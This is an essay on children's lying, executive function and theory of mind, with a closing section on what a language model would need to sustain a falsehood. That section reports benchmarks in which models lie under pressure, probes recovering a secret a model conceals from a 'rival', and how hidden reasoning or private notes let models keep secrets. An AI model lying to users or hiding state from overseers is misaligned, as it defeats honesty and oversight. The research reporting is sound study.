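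Some of the difference could be purely statistical. Almost all peekers over five deny peeking, so a yes-or-no measure of denial can't separate them well. If children's underlying readiness to lie has a correlation of 0.20 with executive function, the correlation for their yes-or-no scores will be about 0.16 when half of them lie and about 0.12 when nine in ten do. Liars divide more evenly when researchers test whether they maintain the lie. In Williams's study with disappointing presents, for example, 25 of 47 liars kept it up. The same underlying link would therefore look somewhat stronger for maintenance than for first lies, though this effect is too small to explain a big difference.

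Lee and Imuta found that first-order false-belief understanding had a stronger link with lying than second-order understanding did, a result that fits Talwar and Lee's three-level model less well. However, the model gives second-order understanding a role only in keeping a lie consistent, so an average across all kinds of lying is a poor test of it. A fair test would compare the two kinds of understanding within studies of how children maintain their lies.

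Children's ages could also make the link with first-order understanding look stronger. Experimenters mostly give first-order tests to preschool children, whose lying and understanding of false beliefs both improve quickly, and second-order tests to schoolchildren, among whom the share who lie has levelled off. Even so, the result agrees with Yeter and colleagues' finding that listeners needed only first-order understanding to notice a leak.

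The link with theory of mind was about as strong in collectivist cultures as in individualist ones. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the link as comparable in size for antisocial lies, such as denying having peeked, and prosocial lies, such as praising an unwanted present. That is a little surprising, because they also argue that prosocial lies develop later and take more social understanding.

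### Could noisy tests hide a stronger link?

A weak correlation between two test scores may reflect a stronger one between the abilities the tests are meant to measure, because unreliable scores weaken correlations. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between children rather than from luck, mood or the choice of questions. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

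Suppose that tests of executive function have a reliability of 0.6 and measures of lying a reliability of 0.5. Correcting for this measurement error would raise the correlation from 0.13 to about 0.24 (0.13 divided by the square root of 0.6 × 0.5). Executive function would then account for nearly 6 per cent of the variation in lying, more than three times the uncorrected figure.

Both reliabilities are assumptions, and the estimated true correlation depends heavily on them. It would be 0.16 if both were 0.8, and 0.34 if they were 0.5 and 0.3.

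Measures of lying are probably unreliable. Most temptation resistance studies record one answer to one question, and a two-year-old's single "yes" or "no" depends heavily on chance, as the false confessions in the Polish study showed. A child who is too shy to name the toy counts as a successful liar. Researchers can't easily check reliability by repeating the task, because a child who has done it once knows which questions are coming. The hide-and-seek task has ten rounds, but they help less than they might because most children do much the same thing in every round.

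### Could age and general ability explain the link?

Sai and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and executive function "play a positive role" in children's lying, and Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues repeat this conclusion in their review of the research on children. If "role" means a cause, averaging correlations can't establish it, and Gao and colleagues point out that most of the studies behind both meta-analyses were correlational.

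Age is the most obvious alternative explanation for the link, because almost everything psychologists measure in young children improves with age. If age correlates at 0.4 with executive function and 0.3 with lying, it alone will produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 between executive function and lying, which is nearly all of the pooled figure. Age could explain more of the link with keeping up a lie than of the link with telling one in the first place, because in Talwar and Lee's study the share of children who lied hardly changed between ages three and eight, while their skill at keeping up the lie improved a good deal.

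Language and general ability could work in the same way. A child with a large vocabulary will more easily follow the instructions of an executive function test and explain away a spilled cup. When Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues tested Polish adults, working memory and task switching predicted nothing beyond what fluid intelligence did.

Noise and age can both affect the pooled correlation of 0.13 at once, with noise lowering it and age raising it. Correcting for noise also enlarges whatever age contributes. The table shows how the pooled correlation changes under two sets of invented figures for the influence of age, using the reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 from the earlier example.

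| | Raw | Adjusted for age | Corrected for noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age correlates 0.4 with executive function and 0.3 with lying | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Age correlates 0.3 with executive function and 0.2 with lying | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

In the first row, almost no link remains after adjusting for age, so correcting for noisy tests changes little. In the second row, the correction doubles a link of 0.07. Noisy tests can be hiding an important link only if some of it remains when children of the same age and ability are compared.

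Some of the link probably remains after accounting for age, since inhibitory control predicted lying among the four-year-olds with the spilled cup and among the two-year-olds Williams and colleagues tested, and the children within each group differed little in age. Neither result rules out general ability as the explanation. A study that also measured vocabulary and reasoning could, but it would need several hundred children to detect a link this weak.

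### Overlap among the abilities

Executive function covers several abilities, so a pooled correlation between lying and all of them together doesn't show which one matters. Results for inhibitory control and working memory can be pooled separately, but the separate figures are hard to interpret because young children who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

In *Latent structure of executive function in preschoolers*, Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 studies that had given children under seven at least two tests each of working memory and inhibition. With several tests, researchers can estimate what the tests of one ability have in common, which removes much of the noise in any single score. Across nine estimates made this way, the correlation between working memory and inhibition was 0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.71). Bandettini and colleagues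 conclude that the two abilities are closely related but distinguishable.

The true correlation between the two abilities in preschool children may be higher than 0.66. The researchers left out three samples with an estimated correlation of 1 or more because they could not calculate a margin of error. These were the samples in which the two abilities were hardest to tell apart. Six of the 14 studies found that a single general ability fitted the scores best, and they mostly tested children no older than four. The other eight found two abilities and mostly tested children of four or five and above. So a researcher who credits a three-year-old's first lie to inhibitory control in particular may be trying to separate abilities that are not yet distinct at that age.

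If inhibitory control helps children lie, with a correlation of 0.13, and working memory contributes nothing, working memory will still have a correlation of about 0.66 × 0.13 = 0.09 with lying, because the two abilities have a correlation of 0.66 with each other. To tell 0.13 from 0.09 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need more than 2,500 children, about ten times as many as in the largest peeking studies. A significant link for one ability and not the other in a study of a hundred children is therefore very weak evidence about which of them matters.

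Researchers also disagree about what each test measures, which adds to the confusion. According to Bandettini and colleagues, one study used the same computer task to measure both working memory and inhibition. That study and three others used the Tower of London, or the similar Tower of Hanoi, to test inhibition instead of planning. Bandettini and colleagues suggest that a young child's score on these puzzles may depend more on sticking to the rules than on thinking ahead. O'Connor and colleagues found that conflict inhibition and planning were both linked to maintaining a lie at ages three and four. These may be the same finding, with the tower puzzle serving as a second test of inhibition.

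Waiting seems to draw on a distinct ability from an early age. Mulder and colleagues tested 2,437 Dutch children aged about two and found that tasks that required waiting, such as leaving a snack alone, formed a separate group from tasks that involved searching and remembering. The waiting tasks resemble the tests with the crisp and the present, neither of which predicted lying in children of about that age. This is some independent evidence that those tests measured a different ability from the Stroop and Whisper tasks, which did predict lying.

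Executive function is also linked to theory of mind. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate link between executive function and false-belief understanding. The link was similar across cultures and largely consistent across tests of executive function, but varied with the kind of false-belief task.

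Executive function could produce this link in two main ways. Children might need it to build an understanding of other minds, or they might need it only to show that understanding on a test. In the story of Maxi, a child who knows that the chocolate is in the drawer has to hold back "the drawer" and say "the cupboard". This is much like what the day-night task requires, so a child might fail the test despite understanding Maxi's mistake. Devine and Hughes think that both explanations are partly right.

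Because of this overlap, the shares of variation in lying explained by executive function and theory of mind can't simply be added together. Executive function accounts for 1.7 per cent and theory of mind for 2.9 per cent, which would total 4.6 per cent if the two were unrelated. If the correlation between them were 0.4, they would together account for only about 3.3 per cent, and executive function would add less than half a percentage point to what theory of mind explains.

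That calculation may understate the role of executive function. Devine and Hughes also found that children's early executive function predicted their later false-belief understanding, while early false-belief understanding did not predict later executive function. If executive function helps children develop theory of mind, and theory of mind helps them lie, then some of the effect attributed to theory of mind comes from executive function.

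## Do these abilities cause lying, or does lying build them?

Children with better executive function or theory of mind lie slightly more often and keep their lies up slightly better. These abilities may help them lie. But lying also gives children practice at holding back the truth and thinking about what other people know, which could strengthen the abilities. Or something else, such as language, may improve both the abilities and the lying. To separate these explanations, researchers have followed the same children over time, and have taught children one skill to see whether the other changes.

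### Following the same children

In a cross-lagged study, researchers test the same children several times on both lying and these abilities. They check whether, among children who lied equally often at the first test, those with better inhibitory control lied more at the second. They also test the reverse, whether children who lied more at first later gained more inhibitory control. If only one of these links appears, that suggests which skill comes first. It doesn't prove that one causes the other, because an unmeasured factor may affect one skill sooner than the other. Parents who talk a lot about what people think, for example, might improve a child's grasp of false belief in spring and the child's lying in summer. The result also depends on the interval between tests. If inhibitory control speeds up a child's lying by a few weeks, tests two years apart will probably miss the effect.

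Zhao and colleagues tested their 97 children three times, about four months apart, and 89 completed every task. The abstract lists inhibitory control among the abilities that predicted how the children's lying developed, but the results are weaker than this suggests. Children with better inhibitory control at the second test lied more at the third, after the researchers accounted for age and vocabulary, but the p-value was .063. If there were no real link, one at least this strong would turn up about six times in a hundred. Psychologists usually require fewer than five in a hundred, and Zhao and colleagues call the link marginal in their discussion. There was no sign of a link between the first and second tests, where the correlation between inhibitory control and later lying was 0.02.

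The number of possible links matters more than the difference between .063 and .05. The researchers measured seven abilities (five parts of theory of mind, working memory and inhibitory control) over two intervals, which makes 14 possible links from an ability to later lying. By chance alone, about one of the 14 would be at least as strong as the one for inhibitory control. Three were, so some of them may be real, but the study can't show which.

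The strongest of the three was understanding that people can want different things, which predicted lying four months later (p = .012). But 91 per cent of the children already understood this at the first test, so the result depends on the roughly nine who didn't. The third was understanding that another person may not know what you know (p = .056).

Working memory and false-belief understanding did not predict later lying. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the game requires little working memory because the child knows where the sticker is throughout. The false-belief result is weak evidence, because only 10 per cent of the children passed that test at the start and 30 per cent at the second session.

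In the other direction, lying predicted only one ability. Children who lied more at the second test were worse at the third at working out how a person with a false belief would feel. If lying built theory of mind, the link should have been positive. Zhao and colleagues hadn't expected the negative link, and suggest that the more honest children may have been more concerned about the experimenter's disappointment at losing.

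Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, used the same game and four-month interval with 104 children in Zhuji, another city in eastern China. These children were older, four and a half on average at the first test, and the false-belief tests were more detailed. In one, the experimenter opened a sticking-plaster box to reveal crayons, closed it, and asked the child what a girl who hadn't looked inside would think was in it.

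False-belief understanding predicted later lying over both intervals. Among children who lied equally often at the first test, those who scored one standard deviation higher on false-belief understanding told about 0.8 more lies in ten rounds at the second. Over the next interval the difference was about 0.9. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, family income and education, whether the child had siblings, verbal ability and inhibitory control. Earlier lying did not predict later false-belief understanding.

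Wang and colleagues call this evidence of a causal link, but the study's design doesn't support so strong a claim. Their claim that lying doesn't in turn improve false-belief understanding is even weaker. By the second test, the average false-belief score was 3.4 out of 4, so many children had little room to improve, however much they lied. At the third test, the researchers added a second-order question to make the top score harder to reach, but the new score was only weakly related to the old one, so it was a poor measure of which children had improved.

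The study also provides little evidence about inhibitory control, which the researchers measured only at the first session and only to hold it constant. They used a game of Simon Says, in which a child must stand still unless the instruction begins with "Simon says." The correlation between inhibitory control and lying was between -0.11 and -0.01 at all three sessions.

In the third longitudinal study, Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman (2019) tested children at about four and a half and again two years later. They looked at lies told for gain, to hide a misdeed or to be kind. According to Wang and colleagues, none of these kinds of lie was related to false-belief understanding or executive function, either in the same session or two years later.

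### Why the three studies disagree

Age explains part of the disagreement. The children in Zhao's study were too young for the false-belief test to distinguish between them, while those in Wang's were about the right age. Zhao and colleagues think the children in the 2019 study were already too old, because nearly all children can manage a simple lie by four and a half, and whether they tell one depends on other things.

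The interval between tests also matters. In Wang's study, the correlation between how much a child lied at one session and at the next, four months later, was 0.53 for the first interval and 0.35 for the second, but only 0.23 across the full eight months. If a child's lying changes that much within a year, we can hardly expect a test of executive function to predict it two years ahead. The kind of lie matters as well. Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman found that children who lied for gain at four tended to do so at six, but that lying about a misdeed at four did not predict lying about one at six, so no ability could be expected to predict that kind of lie well either.

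Zhao's and Wang's studies were also small. Both teams chose their sample sizes to detect an effect that explains about 13 per cent of the variation in lying. The pooled correlations account for far less than that, so either study could easily have missed a real link.

Comparing the scores in Zhao's and Wang's studies reveals something else.

| Session | Average age | Average number of lies in ten rounds |
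|---|---|---|
| Zhao, first | 46 months | 4.55 |
| Wang, first | 54 months | 4.18 |
| Zhao, second | 51 months | 6.21 |
| Wang, second | about 58 months | 7.02 |
| Zhao, third | 54 months | 8.43 |
| Wang, third | about 62 months | 6.99 |

Children new to the hide-and-seek game did about equally well in both studies, although Wang's were eight months older. At 54 months, Zhao's children lied twice as often as Wang's, and the obvious difference is that Zhao's were playing for the third time. The two samples may differ in other ways, but much of what looks like the development of lying could be children learning to play the game.

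If so, the link that Wang and colleagues found may mean that children who understand false belief learn to lie sooner. That would explain why false-belief scores at the first session had almost no correlation with lying on the same day (0.07) but predicted lying four months later. Gail Heyman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, describes a study that examined this learning directly by having three-year-olds play a deception game over ten days. Children with better theory of mind and executive function discovered how to deceive faster. The children would not have matured much in ten days, but the faster learners may have been brighter in general.

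### Teaching children about other minds

An experiment can test causation in a way a longitudinal study can't, because the researchers choose which children get trained. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) began with three-year-olds who did not lie in a hide-and-seek game. There were 42 of them, and none had lied in any of ten rounds, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*.

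The researchers divided the children into two groups that were similar in intelligence, executive function and theory of mind. Over six sessions, one every other day, the first group practised theory-of-mind tasks and heard stories full of words for what people think and want. The second group learned about physical quantities, for example whether an amount changes when someone rearranges it, and heard stories without those words.

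Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive consistently, and the others were significantly less likely to. Gao and colleagues add that Ding's team then had the children play on six consecutive days. Both groups lied more over that time, which again suggests that children learn from the game itself, but the trained group lied more than the other throughout, and the difference remained more than a month later.

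This is the best evidence that one of the abilities causes children to lie. The groups had similar executive function at the start, so it can't explain why one overtook the other. The result also suggests that these three-year-olds already had enough executive function to point at the wrong cup but lacked the idea of doing so. Executive function may still be necessary, since children with much less of it might have learned about minds and still been unable to stop themselves from pointing at the sticker.

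According to the press release, the researchers don't know which part of the training worked. The children may have learned something about language. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. They studied how well the children understood sentences such as "Tom thinks the dog is outside", which can be true even if the dog is indoors. By the end of the study, understanding such sentences contributed more directly to false-belief reasoning than vocabulary or inhibitory control did. Stories full of "think" and "know" give children a lot of practice with these sentences.

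Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on white lies with older children. They gave 115 children aged nine and ten a disappointing present, such as a bin bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and excluded the 35 who claimed to like it. Another 14 did not complete the study. The remaining 66 had four weekly 40-minute lessons. Half discussed stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, bluffing and joking, and the other half discussed stories about physical events.

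Two weeks after the last lesson, the children received another bad present. They scored one point for saying they liked it and a second for backing this up plausibly when questioned. The group that had learned about minds averaged 0.81 points and the other group 0.21. Six months later the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, so the advantage had disappeared. Scores on the theory-of-mind test rose and fell in the same way, as we would expect if theory of mind was causing the lies.

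The researchers measured working memory and inhibitory control before the lessons, and neither predicted which children would later lie. The group that later lied more had started with lower memory scores (41 against 52), although a difference that size could be due to chance. The memory test only required children to repeat numbers in order.

The design leaves some doubt about what caused the change, because each group had its lessons together with its own student teacher. A more engaging teacher or a livelier class could have produced the difference. The theory-of-mind test also used the same kinds of story as the lessons, so familiarity probably explains part of the improvement. Familiarity is a weaker explanation for the lying about the gift, because the researchers deliberately left a story about white lies out of the lessons.

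### Teaching children to deceive

Three years after the experiment with honest three-year-olds, many of the same researchers tested whether, conversely, learning to deceive improves children's cognitive abilities. In *Learning to deceive has cognitive benefits* (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*), Ding, Heyman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 42 children to two groups. The children were about three years and four months old on average and could not yet deceive. Both groups played hide-and-seek against an adult on four consecutive days, but the researchers taught only one group how to win by deceiving. Those children then did better than the others on tests of both theory of mind and executive function.

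The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both groups played the same game for the same number of days. Wang and colleagues object to the timing. The children took the final tests the day after the last game, and four days of thinking about where an opponent will look may improve reasoning about beliefs only briefly. Ding, Wellman and colleagues, by contrast, found that children were still lying more a month after their theory-of-mind training. Gao's lessons had a clear effect at two weeks and none at six months, so an effect measured only after one day might not last.

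The gain in executive function is also surprisingly large. With about 21 children in each group, a study has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least around 0.9 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Experimental Evidence on the Near- and Far-Transfer Effects* (Kassai, Futo and colleagues, 2019) pooled 38 randomised studies of programmes designed to improve children's executive function, and found an average gain of 0.44 standard deviations in the skill each programme trained. A few rounds of hide-and-seek would have to produce about twice that gain to be reliably detectable in a study of 42 children, though some small studies will find an effect that large by chance.

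The gain may not be entirely accidental, though. Pointing at the empty cup takes conflict inhibition, so children who had practised it for four days might well do better on a test of conflict inhibition. But a gain in the skill they had practised wouldn't mean that lying improves executive function in general.

Kang Lee, one of the researchers, goes further in the University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits*, saying that "the kids who lie earlier tend to have much better cognitive abilities." The pooled correlations don't support "much", and early liars would have better abilities whether lying built those abilities or the abilities led to lying. The longitudinal studies don't support the idea that lying builds them, since Wang and colleagues found no such effect and Zhao and colleagues found only a negative one. But these studies tested the idea poorly, and they looked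 at children's ordinary lying, not at deliberately teaching children to lie.

### The missing experiment on executive function

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained typically developing children's executive function and then measured whether they lied more or kept up a lie better. The closest study, covered in *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, trained autistic children and adolescents in executive function or theory of mind and had them play a penny-hiding game. The player hides a penny in one hand and tries to stop an opponent from guessing which. A player can do this without saying or indicating anything false, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about lying. Autistic children may also rely on different abilities when they deceive than typically developing children do. The claim that executive function causes lying therefore rests on correlations, one marginal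 longitudinal result and the speed at which some three-year-olds learned a game.

The findings of Kassai and colleagues show why such an experiment would be both useful and hard. Children improved at the skill a programme trained, but they improved by only 0.11 standard deviations at the other executive functions, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .11). Training in working memory, for example, did little for inhibitory control. Correlations can't easily separate these two abilities in preschool children. Training could help researchers find out which one matters for lying, because it could raise one and leave the other almost unchanged.

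Training inhibitory control would probably have only a small effect on lying, which would be hard to detect. Suppose the pooled correlation of 0.13 between executive function and lying is entirely causal. A programme that raised inhibitory control by 0.44 standard deviations would then raise lying by 0.44 × 0.13, or about 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 9,600 children for an 80% chance of detecting that. If the true correlation is 0.24, as it might be after correcting for noisy tests, they would still need about 2,800.

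Training may have a large effect on lying even when the correlation is weak. Gao's lessons raised lying scores by about 0.7 standard deviations. Gao's team and both of Ding's teams chose children who did not yet lie, and such children may respond strongly if the training supplies the one thing they lack. An experiment on executive function could work the same way if researchers chose children who understand what the adult believes but still blurt out the truth.

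Executive function could also affect lying indirectly, through false-belief reasoning. De Villiers and de Villiers found that inhibitory control at the start of their study contributed to later false-belief reasoning, and Wang and colleagues found that false-belief reasoning predicted later lying. In Wang's study, the correlation between inhibitory control and false-belief understanding at the first session was 0.24. If all of that correlation is causal, a child with inhibitory control one standard deviation higher would have false-belief understanding 0.24 standard deviations higher, and would later lie about 0.06 standard deviations more (0.24 × 0.24), which is a fifth of a sticker in the hide-and-seek game.

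Nearly all of this causal evidence concerns whether children lie, not whether they can keep a lie up. Hide-and-seek doesn't test lie maintenance, and Gao and colleagues combined the two in a single score. Executive function correlates more strongly with lie maintenance than with first lies, so an experiment that trained inhibitory control or working memory would have the best chance of finding an effect if it tested maintenance by asking children what the toy was.

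## Which capacities would an AI system need to sustain a falsehood, and which does it have?

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Companies build chatbots and AI agents on such models. To answer a question, the model scores every possible next word, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that word added. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

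The context window is the text the model can draw on when it writes its next words. In a chat, it holds the conversation so far. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever runs the service and is normally hidden from the user. The model keeps nothing between turns. As *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the software sends the whole conversation again for each reply, and the model processes it as if for the first time.

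Some models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. Chat services often delete it before the next turn. If they kept it and hid it from the user, it would be private state, meaning information that a system keeps between turns and that the other party cannot see. A child's memory holds a lot of private state, but an ordinary chatbot has very little.

A model has more to draw on than the text alone. According to a prompt in *Latent Introspection* (2026), the internal activity a model computes for earlier words stays available while it writes later ones. But that activity depends entirely on the text, so two conversations with the same words leave a model in the same state, as Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The activity therefore can't hold a secret in one conversation that is absent from the other.

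Anyone who keeps up a lie has five jobs, and a child and a language model would do them by different means.

| Job | What a child uses | What a language model could use |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the truth | Memory of what happened | Facts learned in training, or text in the context window |
| Hold the truth back | Inhibitory control | Scoring the false answer above the true one |
| Remember what was said, and to whom | Working memory, then long-term memory | The transcript |
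| Model what the listener knows | Theory of mind | Inference from the text |
| Plan for coming questions | Planning | Chain of thought, or internal activity |

### Representing the truth

A false answer from a language model may be a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated mistakes from lies by comparing what a model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally. The researchers first used a prompt that pressured the model to say something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers agreed, they treated them as the model's belief. They counted a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted this belief, but did not count evasive answers as lies.

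The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Of the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate when asked neutrally (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (-0.60), so ignorance doesn't explain the lies.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones lie much less on this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, gives honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Lying less often is little evidence that a model can't lie, because a model that answers honestly under pressure has to represent the truth at least as well as one that doesn't.

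Researchers can also test whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. They record its internal activity as it processes both kinds, then train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell them apart. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that did this with 94 per cent accuracy on a fairly small model, Llama-3-8B.

A harder test is whether a model still represents the truth while it says something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested models that had a secret, either 0 or 1, in their context and were told to give an ally the true answer and a rival the opposite. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the secret perfectly from the model's last layer, even for a model that gave the rival a false answer every time. When a probe was trained only on the honest conversations, its answers were almost exactly reversed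 in conversations with the rival, because the true answer and the required answer are the same in honest conversations and the probe had learned to detect the required one.

Some signals that seem to track truth may therefore only reflect what the model is going to say. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe's score on Qwen2.5-7B rose when the model stuck to a wrong answer and fell when a user talked it out of a right one. On questions the probe was not trained on, this pattern held for two models and failed for three.

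The probes show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to construct the false answer. Psychologists have a similar problem with toddlers, who may remember the truth but say "no" without attending to it.

### Holding the truth back

In the Stroop task, a person must name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word itself, which may name a different colour. Researchers can describe this task to a language model in text. In *CogBattery* (2026), models answered 93 per cent of items correctly when word and colour matched but only 56 per cent when they conflicted. Humans scored 98 and 93 per cent. On conflicting items, models gave the written word 38 per cent of the time, about nine times as often as people did.

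The larger models did better. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), such errors exceeded the human rate by only about 9 percentage points, and the excess appeared in four models. In a go/no-go test, which requires withholding a response without giving another, none of the nine ever responded when it shouldn't have, while people did so 21 per cent of the time.

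This resembles the difference between response inhibition and conflict inhibition in children. Doing nothing is easy for a system with no impulse to press a button, but giving one answer when the text suggests another is harder. Earlier work supports this. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), models were nearly perfect on a letter version of the flanker task when the surrounding letters matched the middle one, but got only 40 to 60 per cent right when they conflicted.

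Newer commercial models differ in how well they follow a rule that goes against a stereotype. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a sorting test in which some pairings go against a stereotype, such as the one linking men with careers. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 9 percentage points less likely to follow the sorting rule when it went against the stereotype. The gap was about 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.

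None of these tests involves deceiving anyone, and the kind of conflict affects how much interference a model shows. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured how strongly a word's usual meaning interferes when the prompt gives it a new one. In small open models, the interference was weakest when the new meaning was the opposite of the old (1.2 on the paper's scale) and strongest when it was arbitrary (4.0). If the same holds for lies, saying "no" when the true answer is "yes" should be easier for such a model than naming the wrong toy, as it seems to be for children.

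Telling a model not to think about something works only partly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for the word was weaker when the models were told not to think about it, but still stronger than normal.

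A language model can reveal the truth in one way that children can't, through the random sampling of its answers. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a log and asked a yes/no question about it. Even where a model scored the true answer higher, sampling sometimes produced the false one. In the cases where the sampling settings allowed a false answer at all, about one answer in five was false. Sampling should also sometimes produce a true answer when a model favours the false one. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of giving a false answer to each of twenty questions, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of giving the false answer to all twenty. An observer might attribute a true answer to weak inhibition when random sampling had produced it.

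### Remembering what was said

A language model can easily recall an earlier lie because the transcript contains it word for word. In *CogBattery*, models recalled 13.5 of 16 listed words on the first attempt, while people recalled 7.2. Models were also better at identifying the source of a statement, which is close to remembering who said what. A child has to answer the trap questions about the Spaceboy card from memory, but a model would have the whole game in its context window.

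The listener can usually read the transcript too, though, which limits its use for lying. A chatbot lying about a general fact, such as the height of a mountain, has the truth from training, but if it lies about something that happened during its task, the truth has to be somewhere the listener can't see, such as the system prompt or a log of the chatbot's actions. Some parts of a lie may also never have appeared in any text. For example, a liar who has decided what to say about Thursday has to keep that decision somewhere until someone asks.

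### Secrets that exist only in the mind

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can hold an unwritten fact. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. They asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated each conversation 200 times.

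Someone who has a number in mind says "yes" to one of the ten questions and "no" to the other nine. So the shares of "yes" answers across the ten questions should add up to 1, whichever numbers the person tends to choose. For eleven of the models the total was below 0.05, because they said "no" to nearly everything. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess is usually wrong.

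Three models scored fairly close to 1, but that doesn't show they held a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers, 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. With ten numbers, most of its "yes" answers were for seven, the number people also tend to pick.

In a second game, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. The model was counted as contradicting itself when no object on a list of 60 fit all its answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o after 75. GPT-4o finished without a contradiction in 13.5 per cent of games.

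Huang and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the missing secret, but their follow-up gives some reason for doubt. When they told GPT-4o which object it had at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of the games. Most of the failures therefore probably came from ordinary errors over many comparisons.

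The third test was based on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, then repeats, moves and discards them on instruction, and at the end the one remaining number always equals one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, most models got a matching pair in fewer than 6 per cent of attempts. Among models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 150 times out of 150 and o3-mini 145 times, but o4-mini only 54. The trick works with any four numbers, so a model could make them up at the last question and work through every step then, which means that even a perfect score doesn't show that the model retained any numbers from the first turn.

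Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a version of twenty questions. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten things, and another model tried to guess it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen. The reported choice changed at least once in nearly every game. Models with a chain of thought did little better, and some did worse when the choice was a number. In one model, extra training on stable answers cut the share of turns on which the reported choice changed from 37 to 14 per cent, but it still changed at least once in 95 per cent of games.

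Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief, but Shkolnikov objects that there was no belief to drift. He told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time, and that state could not have held option 3 as the choice in one run and option 8 in another. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. When he instead wrote the choice into the context and labelled it secret, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, and the apparent drift almost disappeared.

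The two papers report the same behavior but disagree about what to call it. Shkolnikov's description is more useful for lying because it places the difficulty in making a choice without writing it down. The models have no trouble keeping to a choice once it is in the text.

### Notes and kept reasoning

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that even a better model could not reliably host hangman if it saw only the conversation. If a player has uncovered "_ a _ e _" and guesses K, a host who chose "baker" must say yes, and a host who chose "water" must say no. A system that sees only the conversation has the same text in both cases, so it must give the same answer, or the same mixture of answers, and will be wrong at least some of the time for one of the two words.

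The proof has a gap, because a host that always picked "water" after the same opening message would be consistent without choosing freely. Anyone who replayed the opening could also discover the word.

Baldelli and colleagues then tested four models on Hangman and on a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns they split the conversation into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about each of five candidates that fitted the answers so far. A run counted as consistent only if the model confirmed its own secret and rejected the rest. Each figure in the table comes from 50 runs, and the ranges cover the four models.

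| Where the system could keep its secret | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Commercial-style memory that stores and retrieves past messages | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier chain of thought | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The memory systems failed because they store what people said, and no one had said the secret. In one example the system had recorded that the player wanted to guess "h" and had six lives, but not the secret word. One model's 50 per cent result when the secret was an illness is odd by comparison. A few symptoms may point to one obvious illness, which the model can then work out afresh each time.

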